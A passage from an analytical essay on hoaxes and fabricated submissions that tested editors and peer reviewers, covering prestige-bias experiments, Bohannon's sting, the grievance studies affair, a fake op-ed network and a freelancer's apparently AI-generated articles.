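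They had planned a second half of the experiment, resubmitting rejected papers under famous names, but Boudreau writes that they had to stop after editors detected the study and institutions intervened. He also notes that the papers may have looked dated by then, and that an unknown author at a center for human potential sends a much worse signal than an unknown author at an ordinary university. The study shows that a published paper can fail badly on a second try, but not how much of that failure was due to the name.

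The orthopedic surgeon Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a cleaner test at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* in 2014 and 2015. They wrote a fake study of communication and safety during surgery and listed two real people as its authors, both past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. They randomly assigned 62 reviewers to see the names and 57 to review the paper without them. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the others. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods and other parts of the paper about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

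This time the famous names did not change how many errors reviewers found. In Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), Okike said that both groups found fewer than one of the five planted errors on average. The names may have made the verdicts more favorable without making anyone read less carefully. Or the study may have been too small to show a difference, since reviewers found so few errors that there was little room to find fewer. Only 46% of the reviewers completed the review, according to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts*, although the two groups were similar in sex, nationality and reviewing experience.

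A Retraction Watch reader pointed out another gap in the design. The researchers compared famous names with no names but never tried an obscure name, so one can't tell whether fame helped or whether reviewers are harsher when they don't know who wrote something.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's name affects reviews of a real paper. The paper was by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it and showed each of them at most one author's name. The cleanest comparison covers 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Of these reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Inoua's name, 48% when it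 carried no name and 23% when it carried Smith's.

The paper fared better under Smith's famous name than with no name, and worse under Inoua's obscure one. The harm to Inoua shrank when the invitation already gave his name, because the people who then agreed to review were milder. In that case, he did not do significantly worse, in the statistical sense, than an anonymous author, while Smith kept his advantage. These results come from one paper at one journal, and Smith is about as famous as economists get. The reviewers knew that their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was about.

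Favoring a known author may not be merely a taste. Boudreau argues that reviewers can't observe the true quality of new research and may reasonably use the author's record to estimate it. Smith's previous work might be a fair clue to whether his data are sound. But Huber and colleagues also asked reviewers whether the figures and tables were appropriate and whether the manuscript was well organized. Reviewers can judge both from the manuscript alone, yet they still gave the laureate higher marks. An author's name may be a useful clue across all the papers a journal receives and still mislead reviewers about this one. Similarly, the style that fooled the toy evaluator correlated with quality as long as all the authors were honest.

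Other experiments have found less bias. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 2021). This doesn't contradict the study with Smith, because a university is a weaker signal than a Nobel Prize and nobody's publication depended on these ratings, but it suggests that ordinary differences in prestige matter less. In a 1998 trial at the *British Medical Journal*, which Boudreau describes, hiding the authors' names made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. The reviewers found about two of eight planted errors whether or not they saw the names.

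In the newest large trial, Pleskac and colleagues had reviewers judge each of 530 real submissions to a conference on decision making both with and without the authors' names. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) reports that visible names modestly favored abstracts with senior coauthors, by 0.19 standard deviations for each step in average rank. Disagreement between reviewers mattered more. Fewer than half of the talks accepted under one system would also have been accepted under the other, and reviewers working under the same system disagreed about as much. Adding a senior colleague's name to an abstract therefore helps, but probably less than happening to draw lenient reviewers.

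### Biased evaluators and absent ones

All these experiments assume that the evaluator reads the paper. In 2013 John Bohannon, a correspondent for *Science*, showed that this assumption is often too generous. He wrote a template for a paper in which a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of a cancer cell, and used a computer program to vary the molecule, lichen and cell. He then sent the versions under invented names to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. The data did not support the conclusion, and Boudreau lists missing controls, an implausible relation between dose and response, and contradictory passages. An editor should have rejected the paper on a first reading, but 157 journals accepted it and 98 rejected it. The rest had not decided or answered when he stopped.

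A biased evaluator reads a submission but lets something irrelevant sway the verdict, while an absent evaluator's verdict doesn't depend on what the submission contains. Changing the paper can tell them apart. The evaluator is biased if the acceptance rate changes when only the result or the author's name does. Nobody is evaluating the science if the rate stays the same even when sound science is replaced with absurd science.

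Bohannon did not make either change, so his acceptance count can't separate the two. The journals' correspondence is more useful. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, so at least 51 of the 157 acceptances came from journals with no visible review. Reviewers commented on the scientific flaws in only 36 cases, and in 16 of those the editors accepted the paper anyway. Many journals either did not check the paper or ignored the reviewer who had, which a preference for papers about lichens would not explain.

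Even if these journals wanted money, nothing Bohannon wrote gave him an advantage over other submitters, because every author pays the fee. He also didn't have to study the editors, as Sokal did, or guess which result they would like. When no one evaluates the papers, there are no preferences to learn, so one template was enough for hundreds of journals.

Critics objected mostly to the choice of journals. Of Bohannon's 304 targets, 121 were only on a list of publishers suspected of taking fees without providing real review, and another 16 were on both that list and a respectable directory of open-access journals. Among the publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on the list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. The overall acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how a typical open-access journal would respond, though the directory's 45% is also too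 high.

He also left out subscription journals because, he said, their reviews take too long. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, complained that this made a general failure of peer review look like a failure of open access. That is a fair criticism of how *Science* presented the results, since Bohannon had no evidence that journals without author fees would have done better. The PLOS journal *PLOS ONE* gave the paper its most rigorous review and rejected it. It was also the only journal to ask about the ethics of the work, including how the researchers had treated their animals.

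A more basic problem is that Bohannon, like Sokal, sent out no sound version of his paper for comparison. The same journals might have accepted a sound paper far more often, which would mean they were reading submissions, but not well enough. The rejections are ambiguous too, because a journal can reject a paper without reading it.

Reviewers can read a paper, miss many of its errors, and still recognize that it is bad. In an experiment by Baxt and colleagues (1998), which Boudreau also describes, 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal received a fake trial of a migraine treatment with ten major errors and thirteen minor ones. Only 15 of them (7%) recommended acceptance, even though they failed to mention 68% of the major errors, a figure that people often cite against peer review. A journal that followed these reviewers would almost certainly have rejected the paper.

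Rejecting a paper doesn't prove that a journal read it carefully either. Cobey and colleagues (2020) sent an article that *Nature* had already published to a large sample of biomedical journals, including some suspected of having no real review. Of the 308 that responded, 94.5% rejected it and only four accepted it. Judged by acceptance rates alone, these journals look far stricter than the ones Bohannon tested. The researchers still concluded that journals of every kind might lack adequate safeguards against duplicate submissions, since an editor can reject an article without noticing that it has already appeared in *Nature*.

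## The grievance studies papers, 2017–18

James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian built their hoax around referees' advice, which Bohannon had no use for because he sent every journal the same template. Over about ten months they wrote 20 papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, and used the referees' reports to learn what those journals would accept. Lindsay was a mathematician, Pluckrose a literary scholar who ran the online magazine *Areo*, and Boghossian a philosopher at Portland State University (not the Paul Boghossian who wrote about Sokal). They called these fields "grievance studies" because they thought scholars in them put social grievances ahead of truth.

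When the hoaxers stopped in the summer of 2018, journals had accepted seven of the papers and published four of those. Seven others could still have been accepted, and the hoaxers had given up on the remaining six.

### Obvious nonsense failed

Lindsay and Boghossian had tried a simpler hoax in May 2017, when they published an article arguing, among other things, that the penis as a concept causes climate change. It appeared in a journal that charges its authors and does not specialize in gender. The Finnish sociologist Lagerspetz (2020) notes that a gender journal had already rejected it. The two men accepted much of the criticism of this hoax and set stricter rules for the next attempt. They would submit to ranked, peer-reviewed journals, pay no fees, and confess to any editor or referee who asked whether a paper was a hoax, though not to a journalist.

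They first wanted to know whether leading journals would publish obvious hoaxes, and by November 2017 they had concluded that the journals would not. In their report on the project, published in Areo in October 2018, they conceded that they had been wrong to expect any highly regarded gender studies journal to print anything like the penis article.

*Hegemonic Academic Bullying*, by Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose, was one of the early failures. It argues that hoaxing a scholarly journal run by the Ku Klux Klan would be right, that hoaxes are therefore acceptable when the target is oppressive, and that physics may be hoaxed but gender studies may not. The *Journal of Gender Studies* rejected it without sending it to referees. Pluckrose then did most of the work of turning it into a different paper, on why satire of social justice scholarship is unethical. *Hypatia*, a leading journal of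 feminist philosophy, accepted the new paper.

The *Journal of Poetry Therapy* did accept one piece of near-nonsense, "Moon Meetings", without asking for changes. Lindsay wrote it, the rambling monologue of a bitter divorced feminist, in under six hours and took much of the verse from an online generator of teenage angst poetry. According to Lagerspetz, there was no peer review, so this was another case of a poetry journal's editor liking poems that their author thought worthless.

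### What the referees taught them

After the early failures, the hoaxers studied the literature closely. They started each paper from a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical and looked for published work to support it. All their citations were real. They then followed the referees' instructions, and wrote that they had played "more strongly to biases we were explicitly told would help us be published".

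The hoaxers report that the share of their work that editors sent out for full review rose from 0% to 94.4% (17 of 18) within a few months. They also say that only 16 of their 20 papers ever reached review, so the 17 are presumably submissions rather than papers. Lagerspetz, who worked from the letters and reviews that the hoaxers put online, counts only 11 manuscripts that went to referees. The hoaxers clearly improved, but it is unclear by how much.

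They had a lot to learn from. Lagerspetz counts 37 reviews with an average length of 1,037 words, containing 97 suggestions for further reading.

Some of the referees' advice was political. A referee for *Fat Studies* objected to the phrase "final frontier" because it suggested colonial expansion and genocide. A referee for another paper supplied a new concept, "transhysteria", which the hoaxers adopted. But much of the advice was ordinary scholarly criticism, and a single review could contain both kinds. For *Porn Studies*, the hoaxers invented four men who watched 2,328 hours of pornography in a year and repeatedly took a test of unconscious bias. One referee told them to remove the statistics because a quantitative analysis of four people makes no sense. The same referee wanted the article to be about the researchers' own journey of self-discovery, because otherwise it would be "mansplaining".

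In the Washington Examiner's *The Highlight of the ‘Sokal Squared’ Hoax*, a sociologist argues that the journal showed its ignorance of basic quantitative methods by not rejecting this paper. That seems a little harsh, since one of the journal's referees had spotted the problem but thought the authors could fix it.

### The dog park paper

The best-known paper's author, Helen Wilson, was invented, as were her doctorate in feminist studies and her employer, the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative. Wilson claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours over one year in three dog parks in Portland, Oregon, where she inspected the genitals of just under 10,000 dogs while questioning their owners about their sexuality. She also reported that people stepped in more often when a male dog mounted another male than when a male mounted a female. She concluded that dog parks are "rape-condoning spaces"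 and that they hold lessons for training men out of sexual violence.

The hoaxers sent this paper to *Gender, Place and Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. The first referee called it "incredibly innovative" and said the journal must publish it. The second asked for minor revisions. According to The American Conservative's *Fine Print On Queer Dog Parks*, a referee also pointed out that Wilson had protected the humans' anonymity but intruded into the dogs' spaces to examine them. The hoaxers say that her count of one dog rape an hour was the only one of her stranger claims that anybody questioned.

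The referees did ask for more detail about her methods and material, Lagerspetz found, and the next version described the data collection more precisely. Referees should ask for this when a result is surprising, and it would have improved an honest author's paper, but here it just led the hoaxers to invent more.

The journal published the paper in May 2018. The editor chose it as one of twelve lead articles marking the journal's 25th year because it touched on "so many themes from the past scholarship" in the field. The paper had been built out of the field's existing literature, and the editor clearly liked that about it.

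The hoaxers thought the data were so preposterous that somebody should have objected. Geoff Cole, a cognitive scientist at the University of Essex, disagrees. In *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* (2021), he points out that 10,000 dogs in 1,000 hours is only ten dogs an hour. The hoaxers had also laughed at Wilson's remark that she collected no data in the rain, but a real study found that dogs try to mate more often when it rains, so a careful observer might well leave out wet days. However, Cole leaves out the interviews. At ten dogs an hour, Wilson had six minutes to inspect each dog and question its owner about sex, and a referee who worked out that she kept this up for 1,000 hours might have become suspicious.

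### How outside readers exposed it

Readers outside the field were less impressed. The College Fix mocked the paper, as did Real Peer Review, a Twitter account that exposes what it considers shoddy scholarship. al-Gharbi (2018) traces what happened next. Robby Soave of the magazine *Reason* wrote that he hoped the article was a hoax, although it didn't seem to be one. A reporter for the website Campus Reform then looked for Wilson's colleagues and found none. The institute's website had gone up just before the paper came out. The reporter asked universities that offer doctorates in feminist studies about Wilson, and none could confirm that she had studied there. In July the reporter published an article saying that either the paper was a hoax or Wilson had lied about her credentials.

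The journal asked Wilson to prove her identity and attached a public warning to the paper. A second journal asked another invented author for proof, and Jillian Kay Melchior of *The Wall Street Journal* began working on a story. The hoaxers confessed to her in early August, while several papers were still under review. They had planned to continue until January 2019.

Lagerspetz takes this as evidence that the scientific community uncovers fraud in the long run, which is generous because journalists did most of the uncovering. The weak argument made them suspicious, but they uncovered the hoax because Wilson did not exist. For several other papers, the hoaxers used the name of Richard Baldwin, a retired history professor who had given his permission, so the same inquiries would have confirmed that he existed and had an academic career.

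### Which papers journals accepted

The seven acceptances were of quite different kinds.

| Subject | Journal | Kind of paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dog parks | *Gender, Place and Culture* | Invented data |
| Customers at Hooters restaurants | *Sex Roles* | Invented data |
| Straight men and sex toys | *Sexuality & Culture* | Invented data |
| Fat bodybuilding | *Fat Studies* | Argument |
| The ethics of satire | *Hypatia* | Argument |
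| Solidarity among feminists | *Affilia* | Argument |
| "Moon Meetings" | *Journal of Poetry Therapy* | Poetry and memoir |

Lagerspetz found that papers with supposed data had the best chances. Cole counts five such papers among the 20. Journals accepted three of those five (60%) and four of the other 15 (27%). The difference could easily be luck. If data had no effect, five papers picked at random would include at least three of the seven accepted papers about one time in five. The effect is still plausible because editors like data. As Cole says, data describe the world no matter how an author interprets them.

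Lagerspetz also compared the journals' impact factors, which measure roughly how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The average was 0.891 for the journals that accepted a paper and 1.583 for those that rejected one. But prestigious journals tend to reject most of what they receive, so the difference doesn't show that they were better at recognizing a hoax.

The split between disciplines was sharper. The Washington Examiner's sociologist counts ten rejections, seven of them from sociology journals, and no sociology journal accepted a paper or invited a revision. Cultural studies journals accepted or invited revisions of 11 papers and rejected three. He concludes that his own discipline is better at filtering out nonsense. Al-Gharbi, also a sociologist, instead thinks the hoaxers knew gender studies well but had never learned to write like sociologists, whose journals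 favor quantitative work. If he is right, they had learned what one group of evaluators liked, which was of little use with another group.

The hoax's success rate depends on whether one counts papers, final decisions or submissions. Journals accepted 7 of the 20 papers, and Lagerspetz counts 21 final decisions, of which 7 were acceptances. Lindsay later said that there had been 48 submissions to 29 journals, so about one in seven succeeded. The hoaxers had written that "just about anything can be made to work" if it suits the field's morals and shows knowledge of its literature. Al-Gharbi thinks these numbers refute that claim. They certainly count against it, but the 48 submissions include the months of crude failures, so the one-in-seven rate understates how good the hoaxers had become by the end.

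### What the papers actually said

Most people know these papers from the hoaxers' summaries. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, Cole (2023) examined the papers themselves and found them much milder than the summaries.

In interviews, the hoaxers said the dog park paper recommended training men like dogs, with something like electric collars. In the paper, Wilson calls the dog training "purely metaphorical" and suggests that men might be "metaphorically 'shocked'" out of accepting sexual violence. The hoaxers said the fat bodybuilding paper celebrated morbid obesity, a term that never appears in it. They described the Hooters paper as a test of whether a journal would treat men's attraction to women as a problem. But the customers in its invented field notes talk about wrecking a waitress's body, and one says he might not be able to stop himself. A referee could object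 to those remarks without treating men's attraction to women as a problem.

The biggest gap concerns the paper in *Affilia*, a feminist journal of social work. The hoaxers said they had taken a 3,600-word section of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and swapped in fashionable terms, such as "intersectional feminism" for "our movement". Cole ran the paper through two plagiarism checkers, which found 0.2% and 0% overlap. The phrase "intersectional feminism" appears four times in the paper, never in a sentence taken from Hitler. The paper does resemble Hitler's plan for building a party in a few general ways, such as the claim that a movement can't settle for half-measures. Al-Gharbi reports that a historian of Nazism reached a similar conclusion in the newspaper *Haaretz* and added that the hoaxers had picked one of the least ideological parts of the book.

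Cole thinks the hoaxers wrote their summaries in a hurry and misremembered their own work, though he admits this is speculation. Whatever the reason, the summaries are poor evidence of what journals will accept. We can't tell whether the papers started out wilder and became tamer during review, because the hoaxers posted only the final version of each manuscript.

The mildness does not justify every argument. The dog park paper still argues from how people treat mounting dogs to how society treats women, and readers can assess that step in the published text.

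### The case for the hoaxers

The hoaxers wrote that their result did not show that academia, or everyone who studies gender and race, is corrupt. They claimed that respectable journals should not have accepted even one paper as bad as theirs, let alone seven. They asked readers to look at the hundreds of real publications they had cited, whose claims and methods the referees treated as standard. They also said the referees often wanted more political bias from them.

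They also received four invitations to review other people's papers, which they declined for ethical reasons. They argued that scholars who wrote similar papers sincerely would accept such invitations and then steer later authors in the same direction. Al-Gharbi points out that scholars in these fields often dismiss outside critics as not understanding the field, which is harder to do when they have published and honored the critic's work.

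The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who named the affair "Sokal Squared", was the hoaxers' most prominent academic defender. In an *Atlantic* article excerpted in Subjective Newsreader's *8 October 2018* (2018), he called their success rate remarkable and said the hoax exposed the journals' low standards. Critics objected that there was no control group, meaning no comparable papers sent elsewhere or written in earnest. Mounk replied that statistics were irrelevant, because the hoaxers had set out to show that nonsense could get into leading journals, and getting it published was enough to show that. He also criticized conservatives who used the affair to discredit universities as a whole, noting that sociology journals had rejected every paper. He was critical too of colleagues who attacked the hoaxers' motives instead of answering their criticisms.

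Mounk is right that a claim about what is possible needs no control group, but the hoaxers also made a comparison. They wrote that peer review works extremely well in most fields and that ideology has corrupted it in these ones. As Lagerspetz says, nobody can make that comparison without trying the same thing on other disciplines. When asked why they had not, the hoaxers replied that rigorous papers take months to produce, which is true but does not support the comparison. Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd (2018), thought these fields probably did contain more nonsense than most sciences, but he objected to treating them as different in kind. He was writing a few weeks after a well-known Cornell professor of food behavior had resigned over misconduct.

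Even the narrower claim requires the papers to be nonsense, and Cole complains that the hoaxers relied on their own judgment to decide that they were. He and a colleague showed 400 adults the hoaxers' one-sentence summary of the fat bodybuilding paper. Only 9.8% called the idea ludicrous, and most agreed with it. The summary leaves out the paper's odder claims, such as that fat bodybuilding is already a sport, so the survey measured opinion of the general idea more than of the article. Cole grants that another paper's proposal to make astrology part of astronomy is ludicrous. *Women's Studies International Forum* had invited a revision of that paper when the project ended. An acceptance would have given Mounk a stronger example than most of the seven he had.

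### Praise for rejected papers

The hoaxers considered the referees' comments more revealing than the acceptances, and they quoted many enthusiastic ones. One came from David Schieber, a doctoral student who had reviewed a paper for *Sociological Theory*. The paper argued that a man who masturbates while fantasizing about a woman without her consent commits a form of sexual violence. Schieber recommended rejection and added three pages of detailed suggestions. After the hoaxers quoted some of these, Schieber complained that they had turned his attempt to help a rejected author into an indictment of his field.

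The *Areo* report does list the paper as rejected and calls the comments "selected", so the hoaxers did not hide the verdict. Several press articles left out the rejection, according to the *Washington Examiner* article by Schieber's supervisor. Phipps (2018) makes a more serious charge in *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about*. Editors at one targeted journal told her they had desk-rejected a paper that the hoaxers said had been invited for revision. She also notes that *Hypatia* rejected a paper on classroom privilege three times, with very critical reviews, although the hoaxers called the journal "surprisingly warm" to it.

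Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) argue that the hoaxers mistook generosity for endorsement. Referees often encourage authors whose work they turn down. In the hoaxers' own collection, for example, the editor of *Men & Masculinities* rejected the Hooters paper but called its material "certainly interesting" and predicted that another journal would welcome it. A referee's compliment is therefore weak evidence of what the referee would accept, and anyone studying an evaluator's tastes should look at the verdicts first.

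### Invented data and weak arguments

After Sokal's hoax, Paul Boghossian and Nagel noted that referees generally have to trust an author's data. Lagerspetz says referees lack the means to spot a fabrication. The hoaxers defended fabricating data by comparing themselves to security testers who try to get fake passports past a border. Cole answers that border guards look for fake passports all day, while referees aren't looking for fraud. Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019) reports that in November 2018 a Portland State committee unanimously called the dog park article "an unambiguous example of research data fabrication".

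Fabrication also saved a lot of work. Pluckrose told Cole that Lindsay spent about 90 hours a week on the project, Boghossian about 40 and herself 20 to 30. If they kept that up for ten months, the average paper took them roughly 330 hours. Wilson's fieldwork alone would have taken three times as long. The imitation still took a lot of work, and Soave (2018) observed in *Anti-PC Writers Tricked Seven Academic Journals Into Accepting Hoax Papers* that people who work very hard at fooling others will often succeed.

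The three acceptances with invented data are therefore weak evidence of whether the referees could judge research, except where the conclusions went beyond even the fake data. One *Sex Roles* referee did question the rigor of the Hooters data. The other four papers are a fairer test because everything the referees needed was on the page. "Moon Meetings" apparently had no referees, so only three of those four can be used.

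Of those three, the fat bodybuilding paper has the clearest lapse. It claims that a fat body is "a legitimately built body", just as a bodybuilder's is. Even Cole (2020), who defends the paper in *Why the “Hoax” Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated*, thinks this is probably wrong, since bodybuilders work hard for their size and very few people set out to become fat. The problem could be seen without raw data, but a referee for *Fat Studies* picked out the same sentence and wrote "Absolutely agreed."

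### When pleasing referees becomes competence

Lagerspetz thinks the hoaxers ended up testing themselves. Three people from neighboring disciplines followed expert advice until their papers no longer looked like the work of amateurs. One referee remarked that authors rarely took comments into account so conscientiously. In the process, the distinction between a hoax and a serious paper became less clear. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom al-Gharbi quotes, was reminded of a children's story about pupils who program a computer to do their homework and have to master the subject to do so.

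Cole goes further and argues that the journal should not have retracted the fat bodybuilding paper. The hoaxers had written that the biggest difference between them and the scholars they imitated was that "we know we made things up". Cole responds that this difference is in the hoaxers' minds, while a reader can judge only the text. He compares the paper to a machine that passes the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He argues that if nobody can distinguish the paper from a real contribution to fat studies, then it is a real contribution.

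This works for arguments, as Sokal's defenders had pointed out, but not for data. A reader of the dog park paper trusts that somebody watched the dogs. The hoaxers got better at describing fieldwork, but they could have kept improving for years without learning anything about how dog owners behave.

For papers without data, whether revision improved them depends on what the referees advised. Advice that exposes a bad inference or points to a relevant book makes a paper better, whatever the author's motive for taking it. Advice to agree more emphatically with the referee produces bait. The hoaxers got both kinds, and nobody knows how many of their hours, in the toy model's terms, went into each. The dispute over the affair is largely about that split. The hoaxers thought they were learning to forge knowledge, while Lagerspetz thinks they were learning to write acceptable papers.

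One could test whether the hoaxers learned more than the referees' tastes by asking competent readers who don't share the referees' politics whether the late drafts are better than the early ones. The closest thing to such a pair is the crude paper about hoaxes that the *Journal of Gender Studies* rejected and the one about satire that *Hypatia* accepted. The philosopher Justin Weinberg, whom Cole quotes, called the *Hypatia* paper "a reasonable synthesis of others' ideas about oppression and humor". That is only one reader's opinion, but it suggests that the hoaxers made a passable case for the argument they meant to parody.

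## Opinion pieces and articles under false names

News and opinion outlets also publish writers who don't exist. Some people invent these writers as hoaxes in Sokal's sense, to embarrass the outlet. Others invent them to spread propaganda or collect fees, and hope nobody ever finds out. Both groups have an easier job than the grievance studies hoaxers had, because an opinion piece is short and an editor may accept it within days, without referees.

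### The invented Middle East analysts

In July 2020 The Daily Beast reported that Raphael Badani, a columnist for the conservative site Newsmax, was part of a network of at least 19 invented commentators. Over the previous year the network had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications, including the *Washington Examiner*, *The Jerusalem Post* and the *South China Morning Post*. The pieces praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Twitter suspended 16 of the network's accounts. The reporters did not establish who ran the network.

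The editors said little about why they accepted the pieces, so one has to guess at their tastes from what they printed. Conservative sites in North America received articles attacking Qatar and calling for tougher sanctions on Iran. When Facebook appointed Tawakkol Karman, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who had belonged to a party linked to the Muslim Brotherhood, to its oversight board, the Jewish News Syndicate received a piece attacking the choice. The editors received topical articles that suited their outlook, from people who seemed to know the region. *Human Events* came closest to confirming this. After the exposure, it kept its article online and said that it had found no factual errors and that "we still agree with the thesis of the piece".

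The personas' credentials were also meant to attract editors. Badani claimed degrees from George Washington and Georgetown and a job as an analyst at the Department of Labor. Another persona claimed to have reported for the Associated Press, and a third claimed a doctorate from the National University of Singapore. One claimed to ghostwrite for The Daily Beast, which employs no ghostwriters. Most of the personas also wrote for The Arab Eye and Persia Now, two sham news sites that gave them a publication record.

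One email would have discredited some of these claims. The university in Singapore could find no record of the doctorate, and a national student database had no record of another persona's degree. The photos were harder to check. The operators had stolen several from real people, including a San Diego businessman, then mirrored and cropped them so that an ordinary reverse image search would probably miss them. Other faces seem to have been AI-generated, and a dentist who looked at one for the reporters thought the teeth were wrong.

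Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, was the first to notice suspicious posts by members of the network. The reporters then found that the personas promoted one another's work and that their Twitter accounts generally dated from the same two months. The two news sites had the same registration date and Google Analytics account. An editor who saw only one submission could not have detected this pattern, though they could have caught a false degree.

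*International Policy Digest* had come close to uncovering the network much earlier, in September 2019, when it removed one of the network's articles after complaints about its sourcing. A few days later the network placed a similar piece in *Asia Times*, and by November the network was back in *International Policy Digest* under another persona's name. The editors had dealt with the bad article without detecting that its author was fake, and losing one article did little harm to a network with 19 names.

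The *Washington Examiner* replaced its article with a note about an investigation into its authorship, while Newsmax deleted everything by Badani without explanation. The British site *Spiked* added a warning to its two articles but left them up for transparency. The editor of the Jewish News Syndicate said it was investigating the six pieces it had run, according to The Forward's *Conservative outlets duped into publishing fake Middle East ‘hot takes’*.

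*Human Events* in effect relied on Cole's argument for the fat bodybuilding paper, that readers can judge a text without knowing who wrote it. That is reasonable for one article, but people who saw the same thesis under several names would have thought that several analysts had reached it independently. The false names also hid whether someone with a stake in the matter was behind the praise for the Emirates, which readers would have wanted to know.

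### The perfect pitch

From April 2025, a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard published articles in at least six British and American outlets. In August, the trade publication Press Gazette reported that the articles were probably AI-generated fiction. Most of them quoted named people whom Tobitt could not trace (*Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, 2025). Nobody has established who Blanchard was.

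*Wired* had published Blanchard's feature about couples who married inside games such as *Minecraft*. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes at length from a post in which the magazine's management later explained what had gone wrong. The pitch offered a quirky internet subculture, good pictures and a larger point about love and community. The managers wrote that a laboratory could not have produced a pitch better suited to *Wired*. During editing, Blanchard answered notes promptly and amicably.

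*Wired* should generally fact-check stories by first-time contributors and have a senior editor read them. This story had no proper fact-check and no senior edit. One of its sources, a Chicago wedding officiant who supposedly specialized in online ceremonies, does not seem to exist.

*Wired* became suspicious only when it tried to pay Blanchard, who could not supply the information that the payments system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor then ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. After looking more closely at its details and corresponding further with Blanchard, *Wired* concluded that the story was fabricated. Nobody had checked her identity before publication, and the payments system did so more or less by accident.

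*Wired* withdrew the article two weeks after publishing it, but said in its note only that the piece did not meet editorial standards. Other editors could not have learned from the note that Blanchard invented people, and she kept pitching articles.

In early August she offered a story to Jacob Furedi, the founder of *Dispatch*, a publication for long-form reporting. It was about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought the text sounded like ChatGPT but would otherwise have been the "perfect Dispatch pitch". He could find nothing about Gravemont and asked how she had heard of it. She replied that the town did not advertise itself, that she had pieced the story together from sources such as public records requests, and that his readers would like it because the place was so obscure.

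Furedi asked to see the records requests. Blanchard ignored this but answered his questions about her fee (£500) and how long she would spend in Gravemont (five to seven days), a town that does not exist. Her earlier reply had presented the lack of evidence as a selling point, and she could probably have kept doing that as long as he asked for explanations, but showing him the records requests would have meant producing a document. Furedi accused her of fabrication and alerted Press Gazette.

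Another magazine editor, who stayed anonymous, liked Blanchard's pitch but found it vague and asked who the sources would be. Her answers repeated the editor's wording. The editor turned the pitch down and made up an example of a suitable source to show what had been missing. Blanchard replied that she now understood and sent a reporting plan that included an interview with the made-up source. The grievance studies hoaxers also gave referees what they asked for, but the hoaxers understood the requests. Blanchard, or the software she was using, had followed the wording of the advice but treated a hypothetical source as real.

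*Business Insider* ran two of Blanchard's first-person essays, one about working from home as a parent and one about having a first child at 45, and an editor can look up very little in either. But SFGate published her feature on Disneyland fans and *Index on Censorship* published her report on journalists in Guatemala, both of which quoted people whom an editor could have tried to find. Furedi was therefore partly right in thinking that Blanchard could get away with opinion pieces and personal essays but not with stories that require going somewhere and talking to people.

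Editors sometimes have to write to a source to find out whether a quotation is real, because a web search may confirm only that the person exists. An editor at The Local investigated a freelancer who had quoted a professor of psychology in a 2024 story. The professor existed, but her field was communications, and she said she had never spoken to any reporter about the research in question.

*Business Insider* took Blanchard's essays down within three hours of hearing from Press Gazette. *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) reports that on 2 September its editor in chief, Jamie Heller, told staff that it had removed further essays over doubts about their authors' identity or truthfulness and had "bolstered our verification protocols". These included several by Nate Giovanni. Slashdot, quoting *The Washington Post*, reports that in December 2024 he wrote of having two teenage daughters and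 a small son, and three months later of having two sons aged eight and nine. The editors could have caught this by comparing his essays with each other. The Daily Beast found that another author had sent in a photo of himself with his daughters that a London newspaper had already printed under a different man's name.

Every acceptance also made Blanchard more convincing. One editor asked for samples of her work and received two scholarly papers with her name pasted over the real authors'. He turned her down, but admitted he might have believed her once she had bylines in well-known outlets. Her motive was probably money. *Business Insider* reportedly pays $230 for an essay, and the youth site Naked Politics paid her £75.

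### Three tests of an outlet's politics

Demonstration hoaxes have come from several political directions. In August 2019 *Quillette*, an online magazine known for criticizing the left, published an essay by a left-wing man in his twenties from Illinois. He posed as Archie Carter, a construction worker from Queens who was fed up with overeducated members of the Democratic Socialists of America. He told The Daily Beast (*Quillette Duped by Left-Wing Hoaxer Posing as Communist Construction Worker*) that he wanted to turn the grievance studies hoax against a magazine that had welcomed it, and he called his essay a "little Sokal experiment" in Jacobin's *We Found Archie Carter* (2019). In the essay he praised the community organizer Saul Alinsky, whom he had never read, because his family often brought Alinsky up.

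An editor at *Quillette* encouraged the hoaxer to expand the essay and asked for identification. He had wanted to publish under an alias, but answered that he was tired of hiding and would use his "real" name, Archie Carter, which seems to have satisfied the editor. After publication, members of the socialist group could find no record of him and noted that it had been years since the group organized the sit-ins he described. The editor again asked for proof of identity, and hours later *Quillette* withdrew the essay because Carter had not answered its follow-up questions in time.

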